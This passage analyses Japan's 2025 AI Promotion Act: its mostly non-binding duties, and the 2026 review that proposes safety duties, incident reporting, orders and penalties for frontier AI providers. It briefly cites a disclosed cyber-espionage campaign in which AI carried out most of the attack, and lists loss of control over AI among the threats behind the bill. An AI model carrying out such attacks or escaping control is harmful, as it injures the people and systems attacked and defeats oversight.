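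DeepSeek, a Chinese company, attracted attention in January 2025 with a model that was small and cheap for its performance. The study group had already expressed doubts about model size in the December draft, and DeepSeek seemed to confirm them. Habuka concludes that DeepSeek had little impact on the report. The company also came up in the Diet, because its model described the Senkaku Islands, which Japan and China both claim, as Chinese territory. Ishiba replied that the planned law would let the government begin with guidance and take stronger measures if that proved insufficient.

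The loss of the lower-house majority better explains why the government wanted a short, uncontroversial bill than why it considered binding duties unnecessary. The loss came two months before the draft and meant that any bill needed opposition votes, which Habuka argues made ambitious legislation much harder. But there is little sign that the opposition would have resisted duties for foreign AI companies. As of March 2025, opposition parties had raised no objection to the bill, and tougher rules may have appealed to voters.

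The limits of safety testing are the explanation that best fits the dates, because officials were already worried in May 2024 that they could not define levels of risk numerically. A statute setting a required level of safety would have been hard to write when no one had agreed how to measure it. The lack of an agreed measure is less of an obstacle to requiring companies to report incidents or describe the tests they have run.

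Habuka sees early 2024 as the exception. In his view, Japan had followed broadly the same policy since about 2016, and the two papers of 2024 probably reflected what the EU and the United States were doing. The 2023 white paper's argument for staying close to Western rules became much weaker once the United States seemed likely to abandon its own. Tagui Ichikawa, also writing for CSIS, attributes Japan's soft-law approach to its culture and social background, which may help explain the long-term preference but not a change within a single year.

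Ishiba's priorities may also have mattered. In his policy speech of 4 October 2024, which the Cabinet Office quoted to the Legislation Bureau, he promised to make it easier to develop and use AI and to strengthen the central direction of AI policy. Both aims became main themes of the bill, and he announced them before the LDP lost its majority and before Trump won. MoFo Tech's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation in 2025*, a law firm's commentary, also dates the cautious approach from his appointment. But the passage quoted from the speech does not mention duties for developers, so it does not show that he had already ruled them out.

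### Shiozaki and Taira

These are the government's reasons, or outsiders' guesses at them, and none can be attributed to Shiozaki personally. Neither he nor Taira is known to have publicly explained in 2024 or 2025 why the bill left out binding duties, though either may have discussed it in a speech or party meeting that left little record.

Shiozaki and Taira both had reason to stay quiet. Shiozaki was still a vice-minister during the study group's hearings, and Taira joined Ishiba's cabinet as digital minister in October 2024. Members of a Japanese government are expected to support its policy in public, so their silence is weak evidence of what they thought.

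The LDP AI project team had wanted a minimal binding framework in April 2024, but the party's policy bodies would normally have cleared the 2025 bill. This suggests, but does not confirm, that the LDP accepted a bill without binding duties for frontier developers. Even if it did, that would not mean Shiozaki himself chose to leave them out.

### The critics and the reply

Hiroyuki Sanbe, a lawyer who had worked on the party's 2023 white paper, questioned the idea that rules hold back technology. The Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper, published an interview with him, *Is it true that AI regulations stifle technological innovation?* (2025), on 1 March 2025, the day after the cabinet approved the bill. In its own coverage, the newspaper noted that the bill had no penalties for businesses and asked whether it would keep people safe.

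The study group described the chilling effect on Japanese companies as a possibility but gave no evidence of how large it might be, a weakness that Sanbe's question exposes. Officials had also argued the other side less than a year earlier, writing in the May 2024 paper that innovation and "guardrails" were not opposites and that innovation itself required suitable guardrails.

The Interim Report also cites a survey that supports the critics' case. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought they could use AI safely under current rules and laws, while 77% thought AI needed regulation. The survey does not show that they wanted duties for frontier developers in particular, and many may have been thinking of fraud or deepfakes. But if fear was keeping people away from AI, as the Cabinet Office believed, stricter rules might have encouraged its use.

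The government replied that it would still issue guidance, collect information, investigate serious incidents, and enforce existing laws. Habuka adds that start-ups need clearer explanations of current law more than they need extra rules. This is fairly persuasive for ordinary businesses that want to comply, but less so when a large developer refuses to answer questions. In April 2026 the Miami Herald carried a report that the LDP's own AI panel wanted the government to consider penalties for such refusals.

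## What does the 2025 AI Promotion Act require, and how has it been used since?

The AI Promotion Act mostly binds the Japanese government. Ministers have to write a national AI plan, issue guidelines, study cases of harm and review the law. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. Some companies refused, and in November 2026 the government outlined an amendment that would introduce penalties.

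### What is binding, and on whom

The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025. The first 17 of its 28 articles took effect on 4 June. The rest, which cover the national plan and a new headquarters, followed on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office.

The Act defines AI broadly, covering technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, according to the government's English translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). It has no separate category for foundation models or high-risk uses, so a frontier developer has the same duties under the Act as a small business that uses a chatbot to answer customers.

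| Who | Main duties | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| National government | Write an AI Basic Plan (Article 18), issue guidelines in line with international norms (13), study harms and advise businesses (16), review the Act | Firm |
| Local governments | Devise AI measures suited to their area (5) | Firm |
| Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | Use AI actively, and cooperate with government measures (7) | "Endeavor" for using AI, "must" for cooperating |
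| Universities and research institutes | Do research, train specialists, cooperate (6) | "Endeavor" |
| Citizens | Learn about AI, cooperate (8) | "Endeavor" |

None of these duties carries a penalty.

The prime minister chairs the AI Strategic Headquarters, and every other cabinet minister belongs to it. The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet approves. It can request documents from ministries and local governments, and it can ask anyone else to cooperate where it sees a particular need.

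Article 7 uses "must" for the companies' duty, but commentators have read it as weaker. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), describes it as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", and CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* also treats it as non-binding. Without a penalty the difference is small, though a company's own lawyers may take "must" more seriously.

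Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to an enforcement power. It requires the government to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which misuse or improper methods have infringed people's rights, and give businesses guidance or advice based on the results. It also allows "other necessary measures", but officials could not fine anyone under such a general phrase, and the article gives them no power to demand documents, enter premises or issue orders.

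A review clause requires the government to examine how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social change, and to take any necessary measures, but it sets no deadline.

### One American company under the Act

An American company that trains a frontier model and sells access to it in Japan does not have to notify the Japanese government, test the model for dangerous capabilities or publish anything about it before release. Government guidelines and the Hiroshima code recommend some of these steps, but they are not legally binding.

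The Act does not require a company to report the theft of its AI model's weights. If criminals use the model to shut down a Japanese hospital, officials can ask the company what happened and advise it on preventing a repeat. The company must cooperate, but if it doesn't reply, officials can do nothing further under the Act.

They do have some options outside the Act. The company could still face penalties if it had broken privacy, copyright or safety law. CSIS suggests that investigations of advanced models could draw on the reports that developers submit under the Hiroshima AI Process, although those are voluntary too. The government might also embarrass the company by naming it publicly. Officials could probably do this in serious cases, according to Japanese news reports cited by FPF, but the Act has no specific provision on naming.

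### The government's figures and the upper house's requests

The Cabinet Office summarised the case for the bill on a single page. Japan ranked 12th in private AI investment in 2023, with about $700 million against $67.2 billion in the United States. Only 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% of Americans and 56% of people in China.

The page also used the same survey figures as the Interim Report for confidence in current rules (13%) and demand for regulation (77%). Of the four countries listed, Japan had the lowest confidence and the strongest demand. The Act does more to address investment and use than these two concerns, since it promotes AI and adds almost no obligations for companies.

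On 27 May 2025, the day before the Act passed, the upper house's Cabinet Committee adopted a resolution with 20 requests to the government. Such resolutions have no legal force, but ministries normally take them into account. The first request includes research on AI alignment, which the Act does not mention. The committee described alignment as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes.

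Two other requests are hard to reconcile. The committee wanted investigators to avoid placing heavy burdens on companies or demanding too much disclosure. It also wanted the government to find effective measures for foreign companies and for companies that ignore guidance, even though the law contains no penalties. If new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, it asked the government to consider regulation in proportion to the risk.

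### Does soft law work in Japan?

The best argument for the Act is that Japanese companies tend to follow voluntary guidelines. Yoshinaga (2025) argues in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* that companies that ignore a guideline risk damaging their reputation, losing government support and facing stricter rules later. Leading firms also often sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which makes it awkward to disregard them. She adds that many technology companies were following the older AI guidelines before the government merged them in 2024.

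This is plausible for a Japanese bank or electronics maker that deals with the same ministries year after year, but less so for an American or Chinese developer whose main regulators, investors and customers are outside Japan. Yoshinaga argues that foreign companies could also face restrictions or tighter oversight, but she gives no example involving AI. She also accepts that the approach depends on trust, and that the government may need stronger rules if voluntary compliance fails.

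Another argument treats the lack of penalties as an advantage. A member of the AI Strategy Council made it at the council's 2 June 2025 meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The member said that officials who can impose strong penalties have sometimes been reluctant to do so in unclear cases. Under a law without penalties, the member argued, officials can raise problems early and companies can respond without fear.

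The minutes do not name the speaker, but it was probably Atsushi Okada, who co-wrote the Responsible AI draft with four others. He was the only practising lawyer among the members present, and the comments appear to follow the attendance list, where he comes first. If Okada was the speaker, someone who had helped draft penalties in 2024 was willing to give the softer law a fair chance.

The argument works best when a company wants to resolve a problem, since early conversations are of little use if the company refuses to take part.

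In its 2026 white paper, the LDP reported that foreign AI companies had made some improvements at the request of the government or the party after users generated content resembling famous Japanese works. But the government also met refusals when it investigated companies under Article 16.

### Guidelines, plans and a larger safety institute

At the June 2025 meeting, Prime Minister Ishiba asked for the Basic Plan and the guidelines by winter. The government adopted the guidelines on 19 December and the cabinet approved the first plan that month, after Sanae Takaichi had replaced Ishiba. He had said that developers and users of AI "should observe" the guidelines. But they are soft law, so the American company's position did not change.

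Also on 19 December, the LDP's subcommittee on AI and web3 issued an urgent proposal on Japan AISI. The Liberal Democratic Party wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate their frontier models before release. At first it would rely on other public bodies and private firms for some of the work, and later do it alone. The party asked the government to:

- double the institute's staff from 30 to 60, with Britain's AI Security Institute as the benchmark
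- have every ministry second people to it
- let it pay experts more than ordinary civil servants
- give it stable funding, and make the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for it

This was a considerable change in ambition from the vision paper that July, in which, according to CSIS, the institute had planned to concentrate on healthcare and robotics. Testing a frontier model before release requires scarce specialists and, above all, access to the model. The party proposed to get that access through agreements with developers, so a company could still decline. A company might well agree if the institute's tests could find problems its own staff had missed, which is a reason to fund the institute even without new legal powers.

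When Takaichi presented the draft of the second Basic Plan on 10 July 2026, she promised an "active" review of the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. She also promised to strengthen Japan AISI. The final plan followed on 14 July and included a commitment to keep the system under continuous review.

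### AI White Paper 2.0

By then the LDP had already asked for more. Its subcommittee published *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) that spring, which proposed three changes of outlook, including one from "more or less regulation" to "designing trust". The party meant that rules should work with technical controls, such as model evaluations and audits, and with better public understanding of AI.

In the detailed chapter, the party called the available means of dealing with problems outside existing law "limited" and said it wanted to abandon the usual practice of preparing legislation only after a serious accident. It asked the Cabinet Office to study penalties for companies that act in bad faith and refuse requests under Article 16, so that Japan would not know less in an emergency than the United States, Europe or China. The five experts had raised the same worry in 2024.

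The party also wanted the government to keep examining whether operators of AI that is especially important to society should report on their safety arrangements, an idea from the Responsible AI draft. It did not ask for all seven of the draft's duties.

Recent frontier models had made the issue more urgent. The party cited Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure of a spying campaign in which AI carried out most of the attack. It also cited the company's April 2026 decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release because the model could find large numbers of unknown software flaws. The party wanted Japan's National Cybersecurity Office to lead work on protecting banks and critical infrastructure, and to study the safety reports that AI developers publish. Studying those reports would help, but they contain only what the developers choose to disclose.

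Another theme of the white paper was "AI sovereignty". The party meant that Japan should keep control, alternatives and bargaining power at every stage from chips to applications, while using the best foreign technology where it could. It distinguished this from building everything at home. Shiozaki had taken a similar position in January, when Kwaak reported that Japan was not seeking a domestic replacement for American foundation models. The party's position also fits his 2023 remark about the battleship Yamato.

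If Japan continues to rely on foreign models, it also relies on foreign companies to report problems with them. The party recognised part of this problem, noting that a strategy focused on applications does not settle how to ensure the safety of the underlying models.

### Refusals and a proposal for penalties

In October 2026 the government set up a seven-member working group to review the law. Three of its members, Okada, Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikegai, had written the Responsible AI draft. The membership list is in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

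Shiozaki, now state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the group's first meeting on 28 October. He said the government would review the whole legal framework, including the AI Promotion Act, and that a simple debate about tightening or loosening regulation was no longer adequate. His wording is close to the white paper's. His role at the meeting also shows that his Cabinet Office job includes AI, although a state minister would open such a meeting whatever he thought of the policy.

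Members of the group were unsure how well Article 16 worked. One thought that voluntary information-gathering had worked in some areas but not in others, and that some disclosure might now have to be required by law. Another pointed out that the article refers to infringements that have already happened, and asked whether the state should be able to demand reports when harm is only likely. This question matters for frontier models because a developer may discover a dangerous capability in testing, before anyone has used it.

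In its outline of 18 November, the group reported that the state had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated, according to the same news site. This is the most important evidence so far about how the Act works in practice. The group did not name the businesses or describe the inquiries, so it is unclear whether the businesses were foreign, how many refused, or whether frontier models were involved. Still, even a few refusals weaken the claim that companies in Japan will cooperate without being forced to.

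The group proposed five additions to the law:

- a duty on certain AI providers to take safety measures
- a duty to report serious harm, and to answer the state's requests for reports
- a power for the state to recommend safety measures and then order them
- penalties
- a larger role for Japan AISI

These would apply only to AI capable of playing a central part in serious harm, such as cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or major disruption after a system behaves unexpectedly. Foreign services would fall under the law once their use in Japan reached a certain level. The group was wary of placing the same duties on companies that only build a regulated model into their own products. Most other AI would stay under existing laws and guidelines, and the group still thought it wrong to regulate AI development in itself.

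The penalties would be "indirect". The American company could not be punished for testing its model badly unless it also defied the state. This settles, in the companies' favour, a question that the 2024 slides had left open. The outline is less clear about the point at which a company could be penalised. One passage ties penalties to breaches of orders and of the duty to report, while another refers to ignoring a recommendation, which would come earlier.

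On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill, and Shiozaki spoke at a working group meeting the same day. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that providers of advanced AI would have to take measures against cyberattacks, a requirement apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. A Kyodo report carried by the Chinese portal Sina adds that the bill would include a duty to report serious incidents. It lists loss of control over AI among the threats that prompted the bill, a risk for which the Interim Report could not list any relevant law.

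Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports that disobeying an order carries a fine of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) and up to one year in prison. Faisal also mentions on-site inspections. If these figures are right, the fine would be small for a large frontier developer, and it is far below the EU's maximum. The prison term might worry the developer's managers in Tokyo more. As under the 2024 draft, a company with no presence in Japan would be hard to punish.

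Some companies that the bill would regulate have been more welcoming than BSA was in 2024. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the working group that voluntary efforts were "insufficient" and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It wanted every country to accept the same evaluation and report. Anthropic already writes such documents, so these rules would be less of a burden for it than for some competitors, but it still asked for more than the Act requires.

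Google was more cautious, opposing duties that apply before a model's release and seeking incident reports only for serious harm that had occurred in Japan. This limit would exclude dangerous capabilities found in testing. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that rules that did not cover foreign companies would put most of the burden on domestic ones. OpenAI also gave evidence, but the government has not published its submission.

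The government wants to finalise the bill soon and send it to the Diet. Until the Diet passes an amendment, the American company can still refuse to answer. The November outline did not specify how capable a model must be before the duties apply. The working group has heard doubts about relying on computing power alone, as the study group did in 2024.
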